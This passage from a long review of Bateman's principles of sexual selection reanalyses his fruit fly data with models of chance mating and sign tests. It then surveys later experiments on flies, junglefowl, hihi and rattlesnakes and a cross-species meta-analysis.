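Biologists who accept the criticism disagree about how much it matters. *Biological Sex Is Binary and Rooted in Anisogamy*, which defends the Darwin-Bateman view, describes the criticism of the experiment as severe but objects that popular science books still use it as a key argument in wider disputes about sex differences. *No evidence of male-biased sexual selection in a snake* accepts the criticism of Bateman's method but still uses his three principles as the framework for its own measurements, which did not show the expected male bias. Researchers can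 measure variances and slopes without believing Bateman's values for them. Gowaty and colleagues prefer the name "Bateman's Hypotheses", which fits this use better.

They also describe an experiment that could settle the matter for fruit flies. It would use normal flies instead of mutants, establish parentage from genetic markers that do not affect survival, and have observers record the matings, since some matings produce no young. Later researchers have run experiments that avoid the fatal markers.

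It is less clear how badly the deaths distorted Bateman's own figures. His mutant lines may have changed in the sixty years before the repetition. The repetition also left out series 4 to 6, including the two series behind his famous graph, 5 and 6, in which females gain almost nothing from extra mates. Bateman's sample bottle had too few double mutants, but it was the only one he published in full. Hoquet and colleagues later found the rest of his counts in his laboratory notes, and 41.5% of his bottles failed the same Mendelian check.

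## Bateman's notebooks and the role of chance

Even a perfect count of mates could not have shown Bateman why the number varied more among his males than among his females. He took the difference as a sign of selection among males, but in 1985 the biologist William Sutherland argued that chance encounters could produce the same difference if females stay unavailable for longer than males after mating.

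### How luck can make males vary more

Sutherland used a random-mating model to calculate how much mating success would vary by chance alone. According to Snyder and Gowaty, animals in the model take a random time to find a partner and then wait a fixed time before they can mate again. This wait is longer for females.

For example, suppose a bottle holds three males and three females. The trial is so short that a female who has mated stays unavailable until it ends, while a male is ready to mate again almost at once.

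1. Each female mates with the first male she meets, and any of the three is equally likely.
2. Every female ends up with exactly one mate, so the females do not vary at all.
3. A male who has just mated is as likely as the others to meet the next female, so nothing evens out the males' totals.
4. The three matings can fall on the three males in 27 equally likely ways. In 6 of them each male gets one mate, in 18 one male gets two and another none, and in 3 a single male gets all three.

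Males therefore vary more than females in 21 of 27 cases (78%), and females never vary more than males. This happens even though no male has fought, courted harder or had any other advantage.

The result is similar if each female has time for two matings, again with males picked at random. Two thirds of the time she mates with two different males, and otherwise she mates with the same male twice. Over many bottles, the variance in number of mates is 0.22 for females and 0.74 for males, a ratio of 3.3.

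The difference between the sexes in Sutherland's model depends both on chance and on the assumption that females wait longer than males before mating again. A long wait spreads matings more evenly among the members of a sex. If males also had to wait until the end of the trial after one mating, every male would have one mate too, and the difference would vanish. Schärer, Rowe and Arnqvist (2012), in *Anisogamy, chance and the evolution of sex roles*, say that later writers misread Sutherland on this point.

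That assumption needs explaining. In fruit flies, a female probably needs time to regain energy before another mating can benefit her. The male's seminal fluid also contains substances that delay her next mating, and when experimenters stop males from transferring some of them, females mate again much sooner. As Schärer and colleagues point out, a male that delays his partner's next mating reduces the risk that his sperm will compete with another male's. Past competition between males may therefore have lengthened the wait assumed in the model. The model shows only that males in a bottle can end up with unequal numbers of mates without competing for them.

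Luck can also swamp real selection. Jennions, Kokko and Klug (2012), in *The opportunity to be misled in studies of sexual selection*, imagine a species in which a tenth of the males have a better sense of smell and are twice as likely to find each female. Each female mates once. The researchers compare a population of 500 males and 1,000 females with one of 1,000 males and 500 females:

| | 500 males, 1,000 females | 1,000 males, 500 females |
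|---|---|---|
| Share of matings won by males with the better sense of smell | 18% | 18% |
| Opportunity for sexual selection (Is) without luck | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection (Is) with luck | 0.57 | 2.07 |

Selection for a good sense of smell is equally strong in both populations, but the second has an Is more than three times higher. Luck raises Is by roughly 1 divided by the average number of mates, or 0.5 in the first population and 2 in the second. Bateman's flies averaged only one or two recorded mates each, so luck must have contributed a good deal to his variances.

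This is less of a problem for the claim about slopes, because a second mate gives a male a second female's eggs to fertilize whether he won her by fighting or by luck.

### The published tables

Snyder and Gowaty applied both the statistical and the random-mating criticism to Bateman's 1948 tables. Bateman had reported that males varied significantly more than females in number of offspring in eight of his nine groups, a result he got by treating each fly as an independent observation. In series 2, for example, he used 44 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations minus one) for nine bottles of five males each.

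But flies in the same bottle affect each other's results, since a female who mates with one male may then be unavailable to the others. When Snyder and Gowaty treated each bottle, rather than each fly, as one observation, only two of the nine differences in offspring variance remained significant. Their correction may be too strict, because five males in a bottle give more information about how much males vary than a single observation would.

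Snyder and Gowaty, two of Bateman's sharpest critics, then combined the nine results with a standard method for pooling probabilities from separate tests. Across all his groups, males varied significantly more than females in number of mates (p < 0.005) and offspring (p < 0.001), which was the direction Bateman had reported. Snyder and Gowaty warned that the mutations might have distorted the figures and that the difference might have causes other than sexual selection.

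Snyder and Gowaty also combined the data from Bateman's two graphs in one analysis. Each additional mate was associated with 20.8 more offspring for females (95% confidence interval 13.0 to 28.6) and 28.5 more for males (21.2 to 35.9). The intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence that the slope is steeper in males, but it doesn't show that the slopes are equal. The female slope is clearly above zero. They remark that Bateman could have claimed the first evidence that females benefit from polyandry (mating with several males) if he had used a single graph.

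To find out how much variation chance would produce, they simulated bottles matching Bateman's in size and duration, running each kind 1,000 times. The simulated flies mated with any available partner they met. Males became available again after one hour and females after 36 hours. The male variance in number of mates averaged 3.14 times the female variance. The average ratio in Bateman's data was 2.87, which was not significantly different.

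Snyder and Gowaty chose the 36-hour wait partly to fit Bateman's results. Many of his females had mated with two or three males within three days, so their wait had to be shorter than two days. The simulation therefore shows that luck and a plausible waiting time are enough to produce his ratio, but not that they did, since a mixture of luck and competition could give a similar figure.

### Sixty-five bottles in an archive

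Bateman's published tables gave totals only for groups of bottles, so researchers needed his own records to learn what happened in each bottle. Thierry Hoquet, a historian and philosopher of science, found them in September 2011 in Bateman's personal file at the John Innes archive in Norwich. The 103 handwritten pages contained a table for each of 65 bottles and recorded more than 20,400 adult offspring. Two of the bottles were missing from Bateman's published results.

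Hoquet and colleagues checked each bottle against Mendel's rules. They rejected a bottle if significantly fewer than a quarter of the offspring were double mutants, if that share was below about 21%, or if the counts of identified mothers and fathers differed significantly. This removed 27 bottles and left 38. Two of the rejected bottles had too many double mutants (30% and 34%).

The check removed all 17 bottles of series 6. Bateman's famous graph is therefore based mainly on data from bottles where the method for counting mates had failed.

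In the remaining 38 bottles, the researchers tested each of Bateman's three claims separately:

| Difference between the sexes | Bottles with a significant difference | Bottles where the test was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in number of offspring | 4 | 0 |
| Variance in number of mates | 1 | 15 |
| Slope of offspring on mates | 0 | 16 |

One of the four differences in offspring variance just misses the usual 5% threshold, with a p-value of 0.0516.

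Hoquet and colleagues also compared the bottles with each other. In bottles where females varied more in number of mates, they also varied more in number of offspring, and the same was true of males. Variance in number of mates accounted for 25% of the differences between bottles in offspring variance for females and 18.5% for males. The researchers count this against Bateman because they read him as expecting such a relation only in males, but he claimed only that the correlation was stronger in males. Comparing variances across bottles also differs from measuring a Bateman gradient, which compares individuals.

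They concluded from these results that Bateman's data are "inconsistent" with his principles. They had good reason to reject 27 bottles, but their conclusion about the other 38 depends on what tests on so few flies could detect.

### What three flies of each sex can show

Thirty of the 38 bottles held only three males and three females. The test that Hoquet and colleagues used, the F test, divides one variance by the other and asks how often two equally variable sexes would give so extreme a ratio by chance. With three flies of each sex, the answer is

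p = 2 / (1 + larger variance / smaller variance)

In bottles with three flies of each sex, one sex's variance in offspring number must be 39 times the other's for p to fall to 0.05. In the eight bottles with five flies of each sex, it must be 9.6 times the other's. In one three-fly bottle of series 4, the variance was 1,812 for males and 129 for females. This is a fourteenfold difference, but p is 0.13, so the bottle counts as one with no sex difference.

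The calculations below are this report's own, based on the tables of Hoquet and colleagues. In Bateman's published groups, the male variance in offspring number was, at the median, about three times the female variance. If that were the true ratio and offspring numbers followed a bell curve, a three-fly bottle would have a 7% chance of showing significantly greater variance among males, and a five-fly bottle a 14% chance. About three of the 38 bottles should then reach significance. Three did and a fourth just missed, so the result that Hoquet and colleagues count against Bateman is about what would be expected from his own figures.

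The test for number of mates is even less suitable. In a bottle with three flies of each sex, no fly can have more than three mates, and the two sexes must have the same total. The largest ratio that the test can use is therefore 7, which gives a p-value of 0.25, so none of the 30 bottles could have shown a significant difference.

The test cannot be run on more extreme cases, because it cannot divide by a variance of zero. In one bottle of series 3, a single male mated with all three females and the other two males mated with none. The males were as unequal as possible, but the test gives no result because the females all had the same number of mates. Of the 15 bottles where the test was impossible, nine had males who varied and females who did not. Hoquet and colleagues nevertheless include all 15 among the 37 bottles they describe as having no sex difference.

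The slope test has similar limits. In a bottle with three flies of each sex, it compares two lines, each drawn through three points. If every female had the same number of mates, the female slope can't be calculated. The lack of significant differences in slope is therefore weak evidence about whether extra mates benefited males more than females.

### Counting the bottles

A simpler method can use all 38 bottles. Note for each one which sex had the larger variance, then count. If males and females were equally variable, each sex should come out ahead about equally often. This report's own recount gives the following totals:

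| | Larger in males | Larger in females | Equal | p (sign test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in number of offspring | 32 | 6 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| Variance in number of mates | 26 | 3 | 9 | 0.00002 |

The sign test treats each bottle as a coin toss and leaves out ties. A result at least as lopsided as 32 to 6 would occur about once in 40,000 sets of 38 tosses. The method credits males with more young, but this does not fully explain the difference in offspring variance. The opportunity for selection (I), which allows for differences in the mean, is still larger in males in 30 bottles and smaller in 7, with one tie (p of about 0.0002).

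Hoquet and colleagues anticipated and rejected this kind of count. They argue that animals can choose or compete only within their own population, so an analysis that combines populations violates the basic logic of sexual selection. This is a good objection to pooling males from different bottles and calculating a single variance, because a male in a crowded, productive bottle might then seem to have beaten a male he never met. The sign test avoids this problem because it compares males and females within each bottle and combines only the results of those comparisons.

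Another objection is that an overall result can mislead unless the bottles are a random sample of populations and the effect is consistent across them. This objection would matter for a claim about fruit flies in general, but the count supports only the conclusion that male variance tended to be larger in these bottles.

Hoquet and colleagues also cite the bottles with little or no sex difference as evidence against Bateman, who they say expected males always to have the greater variance. But with so few flies in each bottle, chance alone would produce some exceptions. If the true variance among males were three times that among females, females would still show the larger variance in a quarter of the three-fly bottles. About nine of the 38 bottles would be exceptions, and six actually were.

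The researchers themselves acknowledge that "one simple explanation" for their results is that each bottle held too few flies to reveal a sex difference, and that larger samples might well show one.

The markers are a more serious worry than the pooling. Bateman used three arrangements, and the male excess was not equally strong in all of them:

| Markers of the parents | Bottles | Offspring variance larger in males | Mate variance larger in males / females / equal |
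|---|---|---|---|
| Five of each sex, ten different markers | 8 | 8 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| Males with Plum, Hairless and Stubble; females with Curly, Curly-Lobe and Microcephalous | 19 | 17 | 14 / 2 / 3 |
| The same six markers, swapped between the sexes | 11 | 7 | 4 / 1 / 6 |

Males were more unequal in seven of the eleven swapped bottles, which could be due to chance. Perhaps Plum, Hairless and Stubble make flies of either sex more unequal, which would have exaggerated the male excess in the 19 bottles where males carried them. But the difference between 17 of 19 and 7 of 11 could also be due to chance. Males were more unequal in all three arrangements, so the markers may explain part of the excess but probably not all of it.

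### Luck or competition

The count supports Bateman's claim that variance was greater in males than in females in these bottles, but not his explanation for it. Snyder and Gowaty had predicted that new observations would show greater variance in males simply because female fruit flies take longer than males to mate again.

Ten of the three-fly bottles allow a direct comparison with chance, because every female in them had exactly one recorded mate, as in the first worked example. This report calculated how often each pattern should occur if females mated at random, and how often if one male in each bottle was twice as likely as either rival to get each mating:

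| Mates of the three males | Bottles found | Expected from luck alone | Expected if one male had the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 2, 1 and 0 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 3, 0 and 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Chance alone fits the data well, but so does a twofold advantage for one male. Ten bottles are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the records may miss some matings.

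Research on other populations makes both explanations plausible. *More than just noise* predicts that chance plays a larger part in mating success when populations are small, and Bateman's were very small. Chance also matters more in short trials. The University of Oxford's *Competitive mating strategies may not give the full picture of reproductive success* reports that variance in mating success falls sharply over time in several animal species, mostly because individuals mate at random. Some males that had not mated after three days in Bateman's milk bottles might have done so with more time.

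*Poisson distribution of male mating success in laboratory populations of Drosophila melanogaster* cites substantial evidence that male fruit flies differ genetically in mating success and that larger males tend to do better. However, the Poisson distribution in its title is what would result if each mating went to a random male.

To distinguish luck from competition, a researcher must measure a trait that differs among the males, such as size, and record whether males with more of it get more mates. Bateman recorded only each fly's age and marker.

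## Later experiments with flies and birds

Later researchers have repeated Bateman's experiment with a harmless genetic marker and direct observation of mating. In *Evidence for stronger sexual selection in males than in females*, Davies, Janicke and Morrow (2023) measured the success of ordinary red-eyed fruit flies in groups whose other members carried a gene for brown eyes. They had first crossed the brown-eyed flies repeatedly with ordinary ones, so the two kinds differed in little besides eye colour and should have survived equally well. A fly has brown eyes only if it inherits the gene from both parents, so all the young of an ordinary red-eyed parent have red eyes. The researchers also recorded matings directly, so two flies counted as mates even if they had no young together.

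All three of Bateman's principles held. Males varied significantly more than females in number of mates and number of offspring, and their Bateman gradient was significantly steeper. The deaths of double mutants cannot explain these differences.

The experiment is better evidence about males than about females, because few females mated a second time. The female gradient therefore depends on a few flies and is only a rough estimate of how a second mate affects a female's number of offspring. Rare remating also keeps females from varying much in number of mates, as in Sutherland's model, so the difference in variance between the sexes could still arise without any contest between males.

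### Adding males

McDonald and colleagues compared their flies directly with what chance alone would produce. They wanted to know whether a surplus of males strengthens sexual selection, as biologists have often assumed. *Sex ratio affects sexual selection against mutant alleles in a locus-specific way* splits this idea into two assumptions, both of which biologists have questioned: that a higher ratio of males to females increases the opportunity for sexual selection (Is), and that a higher Is means stronger selection.

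The researchers set up 82 groups of eight flies, with either six males and two females, four of each, or three males and five females. All the flies were five to eight days old, so the females were mature, unlike some of Bateman's. One observer watched each group for four hours a day over three days and recorded every mating. Between sessions each female laid her eggs alone in a vial, so the mother of each offspring was known.

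To identify fathers, the researchers gave one male in each group, the "focal" male, a gene that roughens the surface of the eye. His rivals and all the females had white eyes. The gene for white eyes sits on the X chromosome, which a son gets only from his mother, so all sons had white eyes whoever their father was. Daughters had red eyes if the focal male was their father and white eyes if a rival was. The researchers therefore measured a focal male's success by counting his daughters. They gave him rough eyes because white-eyed flies see poorly, and normal sight would have given him an unfair advantage.

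| | 6 males, 2 females | 4 males, 4 females | 3 males, 5 females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| Opportunity for selection (I) in males | 2.60 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| 95% interval for I | 1.35 to 5.55 | 0.88 to 2.62 | 0.44 to 1.31 |
| Male Is compared with random mating (p) | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Female Is compared with random mating (p) | 0.004 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

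The opportunity for selection among males was about three times as high in groups with surplus males as in groups with surplus females. Male Is also tended to be higher in the groups with surplus males, though the intervals overlapped. To test how much of this chance could explain, the researchers randomly reassigned the matings observed in each group among its males and females and recalculated Is, repeating this 10,000 times for each sex ratio. The random matings produced the same rise in male Is, and the real matings were not significantly more unequal among males than the random ones at any of the three sex ratios.

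Females, by contrast, varied less in their number of mates than expected by chance at every sex ratio. Males therefore varied more than females in this experiment because something reduced the variation among females. McDonald and colleagues suggest that females refuse to mate once they have enough sperm, or that males prefer females that have not yet mated.

The number of offspring a male had still depended strongly on his number of mates. The male Bateman gradient was clearly positive (p < 0.001) and did not differ between the three sex ratios (p = 0.80), while the female gradient was flat (p = 0.82). Including focal males that never mated makes the male gradient steeper, but in a second analysis limited to males that had mated, those with more mates also had more offspring. These males may have gotten their extra mates by chance.

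Male fruit flies may still compete for mates. McDonald and colleagues reared all their flies under the same conditions, which may have removed differences in size and strength that would matter elsewhere. When there was a surplus of males, females mated with more partners, probably because the males harassed them more, so each male's sperm faced more rivals. The share of a female's young that a male fathered also seemed to matter more in these groups, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.054, or 0.033 without males that had mated only with sterile females). A surplus of males may thus favour those whose sperm compete well, whether or not they fight well.

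### Junglefowl and the matings that leave no young

Red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, offer a harder test because the males form dominance hierarchies. In *The measure and significance of Bateman's principles* (2014), Collet, Dean and colleagues watched 13 groups of three males and four females for ten days each in outdoor pens near Oxford. They collected the eggs, incubated them for a week and used genetic tests to identify both parents of all 254 embryos. Counting embryos so early left little time for deaths to distort the result.

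The researchers first counted mates the usual way, by parentage. By this count, the opportunity for selection was almost twice as high in males as in females, and the opportunity for sexual selection was about four times as high. Differences in number of mates accounted for 56.9% of the variance in offspring number among males and 24.1% among females.

Then they added the matings they had seen that produced no embryos. Of all the pairs they saw mating, 29.4% had no offspring together. Including them changed every figure:

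| | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| **Partners who shared offspring** | | |
| Opportunity for sexual selection (Is) | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Variance in offspring number explained by number of mates | 56.9% | 24.1% |
| Raw Bateman gradient (embryos per mate) | 4.23 | 1.87 |
| **All known partners** | | |
| Opportunity for sexual selection (Is) | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Variance in offspring number explained by number of mates | 42.5% | 5.4% |
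| Raw Bateman gradient (embryos per mate) | 2.82 | 1.50 |

The gradient falls when matings are observed rather than inferred from parentage. In a hypothetical example, two males each mate with two females. The first fathers four embryos with each female. The second fathers four with one female and none with the other, because a rival's sperm fertilizes her eggs. An observer would record two mates for each male, so the number of mates could not explain why the first has twice as many offspring. A genetic test of the embryos would detect two mates for the first male and only one for the second. The extra mate would then seem to account for the four extra embryos, although the difference came from competition between sperm.

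In the junglefowl, the parentage method overstated the male gradient by 50% and the female gradient by 25%. Including all known partners narrowed the gap between the sexes from 2.36 embryos per mate to 1.32. With the parentage counts, Collet and colleagues found the male gradient significantly steeper than the female gradient (p = 0.002). With all known partners, the 95% intervals overlap (1.7 to 3.9 for males and 0.4 to 2.5 for females), which makes the difference less certain but doesn't rule it out.

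The observers also missed 7.3% of all known mates, which they learned of only from the embryos. They must have missed some matings that left no young as well. If so, the parentage method exaggerates the gradients even more than these figures indicate.

### How a third factor can produce a gradient

Even a complete list of matings leaves a Bateman gradient open to confounding by a third factor, such as dominance. Suppose that dominant males win more females and also the most fertile ones:

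| Male | Mates | Eggs per mate | Offspring | Offspring if all females were equally fertile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking | 1 | 20 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Middle-ranking | 2 | 30 | 60 | 66.7 |
| Dominant | 3 | 40 | 120 | 100 |

The slope through the actual numbers is 50 offspring per mate. But the six females average only 33.3 eggs each, so a male would gain that many on average from one more female picked at random. Rank accounts for the rest of the slope. In relative terms, the gradient is 1.5, but the value of an additional mate is 1.0.

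A trade-off can also hide some of the value of mates. In some species, males that hold many females give each of them less sperm than their rivals do. If these males have about as many offspring as males with fewer mates, the Bateman gradient will be too shallow.

Collet and colleagues suspected that their data on hens were confounded, because males may prefer hens that lay many eggs. High egg production could then lead to more mates, instead of resulting from them. The usual analysis suggested that a hen did best with about 2.3 partners, close to the average of 2.1 that hens actually had, but with this possible confounding, the match is not enough to show that hens choose the best number of mates for themselves.

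The researchers tested in two ways whether additional mates made hens more fertile. First, they checked whether a hen's daily chance of laying a fertile egg rose as she gained partners. Hens with more partners were more likely to lay from the beginning, and their chances did not rise over the ten days. Second, the researchers put 13 hens through two rounds of mating on three consecutive afternoons, one round with the same male each time and one with three different males, in random order. Over the following week, the hens laid no more eggs after mating with three males than after mating with one (p = 0.69). The researchers calculated that they had a 79% chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference in the pens between hens with one mate and hens with two.

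The female gradient in these birds is therefore probably a by-product of differences in fertility. The experiment does not rule out other benefits, because each treatment lasted only a week and the experiment counted eggs without following the chicks' health or survival. Both treatments included three matings, so the experiment tested the value of different partners rather than additional matings.

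For males, the main third factor was share of paternity, the proportion of each mate's embryos that a male fathered. Males with many mates also tended to father a larger share with each. When Collet and colleagues allowed for this and for the fertility of a male's mates, the male gradient fell from 2.82 to 1.67 embryos per mate. Share of paternity accounted for 68.5% of the variance in male offspring number, and number of mates accounted for 27.8%. The corrected male gradient is not comparable with the female gradient of 1.50, which still includes the effect of fertility. The mating experiment suggests that a similar correction would leave little of the female gradient.

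Collet and colleagues attribute the link between a male's number of mates and his share of paternity to dominance. A dominant male can reach more females and mate repeatedly with each, which gives his sperm an advantage. Removing the effect of paternity share is the right way to measure the benefit of one more mate, but it would omit part of the benefit of dominance, because a dominant male gains from both more mates and a larger share of paternity.

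The same birds also give reason for caution about selection on lasting traits. Nine of the males took part in more than one group, and a male's success relative to his rivals in one group did not predict his relative success in the next group that season. Success seems to have depended mostly on the other birds in his group, or on luck. Nine males is a small sample, but the result is not what one would expect if the same strong males always won.

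### Nine simulated scenarios

Experimenters can seldom assign mates to males at random, so it would help to know which third factors most distort the estimated benefit of additional mates. Sanghvi and colleagues simulated males that mate with an average of eight females, one after another. A male's number of young with each female equals the number of usable sperm she keeps or the number of eggs she sets aside for him, whichever is smaller. In one scenario, number of mates is unrelated to any other trait, so the gradient measures the true value of additional mates. In each of the other eight, number of mates is correlated with one other trait, at 0.71 or −0.71.

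They ran every scenario in four settings. Two resemble fruit flies, with 6,000 sperm per male and 800 eggs per female, and two resemble junglefowl, with 10 million sperm and 100 eggs. One of each pair has sperm competition, meaning that every female also mates with a second male before fertilising any eggs. Each scenario had 20 runs of 2,000 males in each setting. The table shows how the gradient changed relative to the scenario without confounding:

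| What males with more mates also have | Junglefowl-like, no sperm competition | The three other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else (no confounding) | Baseline | Baseline |
| Mates with more eggs | Steeper | Steeper |
| Mates that set aside a larger share of their eggs for them | Steeper | Steeper |
| Mates that keep more of their sperm | No change | Steeper |
| More sperm to begin with | No change | Steeper |
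| A larger share of sperm able to fertilise | No change | Steeper |
| Less sperm to begin with | No change | Shallower |
| A smaller share of sperm able to fertilise | No change | Shallower |
| A habit of giving each female less of their sperm | No change | Steeper |

Sanghvi and colleagues found that the two factors concerning eggs had the strongest effects, especially in the junglefowl-like setting without sperm competition. In that setting, even a male's eighth mate keeps more than 80,000 usable sperm but has set aside only 12 or 13 eggs for him, so the number of eggs, rather than the number or quality of his sperm, limits how many young they have. With the correlation the researchers chose, a male with 10% more mates than average has mates with about 7% more eggs, and so has nearly 18% more young instead of 10%. The relative gradient is therefore about 1.7 when it should be about 1.0.

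In the fly-like setting without sperm competition, males can run out of sperm. Each male gives a female 30% of what he has left. After losses, his first mate keeps 630 usable sperm, his sixth about 106 and his seventh about 74, while each has set aside 100 eggs. Sperm therefore limit his young from the seventh mate onward, and a male with more sperm fathers more young. A male who gives each female less sperm also has more left for later mates, which explains the surprising last row of the table. Sperm competition makes sperm traits matter even when sperm are plentiful, because a male's share of the young depends on how many of his sperm are in the female compared with his rival's.

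In the simulations, a male preference for fertile females can inflate the male gradient most in animals with very few eggs and very many sperm, so studies of these animals can most easily overstate Bateman's principle. These are also the animals in which the theory expects males to gain most from additional mates. The simulations cannot show how often this happens in nature, because the researchers set the strength of each correlation themselves and their males never fight or interfere with one another.

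### Looking at the order of mating

To detect confounding, Sanghvi and colleagues suggest recording the order in which each male mates and how many young he has with each female. A researcher can then plot the number of young per female against mating order, with separate lines for males that had few mates and males that had many.

If the lines for males with many mates and males with few coincide, number of mates is not confounded by any of the simulated traits. If males with many mates have more young with every female, from the first onward, their mates probably have more eggs or reserve more eggs for them. If the lines start together but the line for males with many mates falls more slowly, those males probably have more or better sperm, or lose less of it inside the female.

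The method works best without sperm competition. When sperm compete, males with more sperm also have more young from their first mate onward, so their line on the plot looks like that of males with more fertile mates. The plot would still reveal a problem, but the researcher would need other measurements to find its cause.

If researchers have measured the third factor, they can include it in the regression along with number of mates. This gives a partial Bateman gradient, which estimates the effect of number of mates when the third factor is held constant. In the simulations, this brought the gradient close to its unconfounded value. Collet and colleagues made a similar correction when they accounted for paternity share in junglefowl.

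Correcting for female fertility can also remove part of the benefit that a male gains from having more mates. If fertile females seek out males that already have several mates, then having more mates causes a male to win fertile females, and their eggs are part of his gain. Sanghvi and colleagues call such a factor a mediator and warn against adjusting for it. Regression alone cannot show whether fertility is a confounder or a mediator in a given species, so researchers need an experiment or good knowledge of how the animals behave.

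### A songbird and a rattlesnake

Some populations don't show Bateman's pattern, and whether one does can depend on when researchers count the young. The hihi is a New Zealand songbird whose males are larger and more colourful than its females. Most hihi live in pairs, but on average 68% of the chicks in a nest are fathered by males outside the pair. Walker, Ewen and colleagues followed a closed population on the island of Tiritiri Matangi through one breeding season (*Sexually selected dichromatism in the hihi Notiomystis cincta*, 2014). They sampled living chicks, dead chicks and unhatched embryos, and calculated gradients for 91 males and 91 females.

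Offspring number rose more steeply with number of mates in males than in females when offspring were counted at fertilisation. When only young that survived to leave the nest were counted, the slopes no longer differed between the sexes, and neither did the variance in offspring number. Only 243 of the 483 sampled offspring survived that long.

Males' additional fertilisations may tend to produce embryos or chicks that die, but random deaths could also explain this result. If half the young died by chance, both slopes and the difference between them would halve, and luck in survival would add noise. A real difference would then be harder to detect, although the relative gradients would stay about the same. Counting mates by parentage, as Walker and colleagues did, may also have exaggerated the difference at fertilisation, since in the junglefowl this method steepened the male gradient more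 than the female one. The hihi results therefore show that an advantage in fertilisations need not appear in surviving young, but they do not show that males and females gain equally from additional mates.

The western diamond-backed rattlesnake looks like a species in which Bateman's principles should hold. Males fight over females and are larger than them, and in the Arizona population behind *No evidence of male-biased sexual selection in a snake* there were two males for every female. The researchers used ten years of data on 108 young, their 18 mothers and 27 fathers:

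| Measure | Males | Females | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection (I) | 0.360 | 0.424 | 0.430 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection (Is) | 0.069 | 0.284 | 0.073 |
| Relative Bateman gradient | 0.588 | 0.151 | Neither differs significantly from 0 |
| Jones index | 0.155 | 0.080 | 0.089 |

None of the measures showed a significant male bias, and both kinds of variance were higher in females. Longer males, which have an advantage in fights, did not have significantly more mates or young. The male gradient was nevertheless about four times the female one. There were too few snakes to tell whether this difference was real or due to chance.

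The study also left out every snake that had no young. The researchers had a good reason to do this for females, since a female rattlesnake breeds only when she has enough energy, whether or not males are available. For males, however, it removes those that lost any competition for mates. Among 27 yearly records of breeding males of known length, 24 had one mate and three had two, which gives an Is of 0.08. Adding one unsuccessful male for each of these records would raise Is to 1.16. The researchers acknowledge that excluding unsuccessful males may understate how much males vary.

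If male bias really is weak in this population, its mating seasons may help explain why. These rattlesnakes mate in two seasons a year, so a male that fails in one has another chance. Females also store sperm for long periods and can have young by several males in one litter, which spreads fatherhood among more males. But multiple fathers alone cannot explain the weak bias, because earlier studies found stronger selection on males in northern water snakes, black rat snakes, copperheads and puff adders, whose litters or clutches can also have several fathers. Those populations mate in only one season a year. The researchers propose comparing one-season and two-season populations of the same species, which is possible in copperheads.

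## Whether males gain more from extra mates across species

Male fruit flies and junglefowl roughly fit Bateman's principle, while the rattlesnake results were too uncertain to show whether male rattlesnakes do. Studies of single species cannot show what is typical across species, so researchers use meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies.

Janicke and colleagues published the main meta-analysis of all three of Bateman's claims in 2016. They screened 2,181 papers and kept only those that measured both sexes, because researchers who study just one sex may have chosen it because it showed signs of mate choice. They also excluded Bateman's own experiment because of its flaws. This left 72 studies of 66 species.

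### One scale for 66 species

Offspring numbers are not directly comparable between species as different as snakes and flies, so Janicke and colleagues first converted each study's sex difference into an effect size, a number without units. For I and Is, they divided the males' coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) by the females' and took the natural logarithm, so zero means that the sexes vary equally and a positive number means that males vary more. For the gradient, they used Hedges' d, which expresses the difference between the male and female slopes relative to the scatter in the data. They then averaged the effect sizes, giving more weight to precise studies. Related species tend to be alike because they share ancestors, so results from five species of fruit fly are not independent. To account for this, the researchers built a family tree of the 66 species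 and used a model that assumed more similar effect sizes in species that share more of their history.

| Difference between the sexes | Estimates | Effect size | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for selection (I) | 81 | 0.432 | 0.06 to 0.80 | 0.022 |
| Opportunity for sexual selection (Is) | 88 | 0.151 | −0.15 to 0.46 | 0.343 |
| Bateman gradient | 76 | 0.344 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 0.033 |

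An effect size of 0.432 means that the coefficient of variation in offspring number is about 1.5 times as large in males as in females. I is the square of that coefficient, so it is about 2.4 times as large in males, with an interval of 1.1 to 5 times. Males also have a larger Is, by a factor of about 1.4, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The average sex difference in the gradient, a d of 0.344, cannot be converted into a number of extra offspring. By the usual convention, it falls between a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5), and it is hard to detect in a single study. With 27 males and 18 females, as in the rattlesnake study, it would give a t statistic of about 1.1 on average, but significance requires about 2. Many studies should therefore find no significant sex difference even if the average is right.

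### How much the meta-analysis confirms

The paper's title describes Darwinian sex roles as "confirmed across the animal kingdom", which is stronger than the results support. Two of the three measures show a significant male bias, but both intervals come close to zero. For the third, Is, the less precise studies tended to report a larger male bias. This suggests that some small studies that found less male bias were never published, so the true average may be even lower than 0.151. Janicke and colleagues found no such pattern for I or the gradient.

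The averages also cover very different species. Q, a statistic that measures how much results vary between studies, was 541 for the sex difference in gradients. It would have been about 75 if every study had estimated the same true difference and the results varied only through sampling error. By a standard conversion, about 86% of the variation reflects real differences between studies. In bony fishes, the average sex difference in both I and the gradient was close to zero, and in some pipefish and birds, females are under stronger sexual selection than males. The results therefore support a male bias on average, but not Bateman's claim that it holds in all but a few very primitive organisms.

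Janicke and colleagues believe their test was conservative. Species with reversed sex roles are probably over-represented, because biologists like to test Bateman's principles on species that theory predicts will be exceptions. Of the 96 sets of estimates, 16 came from species in which only males care for the young. The measures also largely miss competition between sperm inside the female, which the researchers suspect adds to selection on males.

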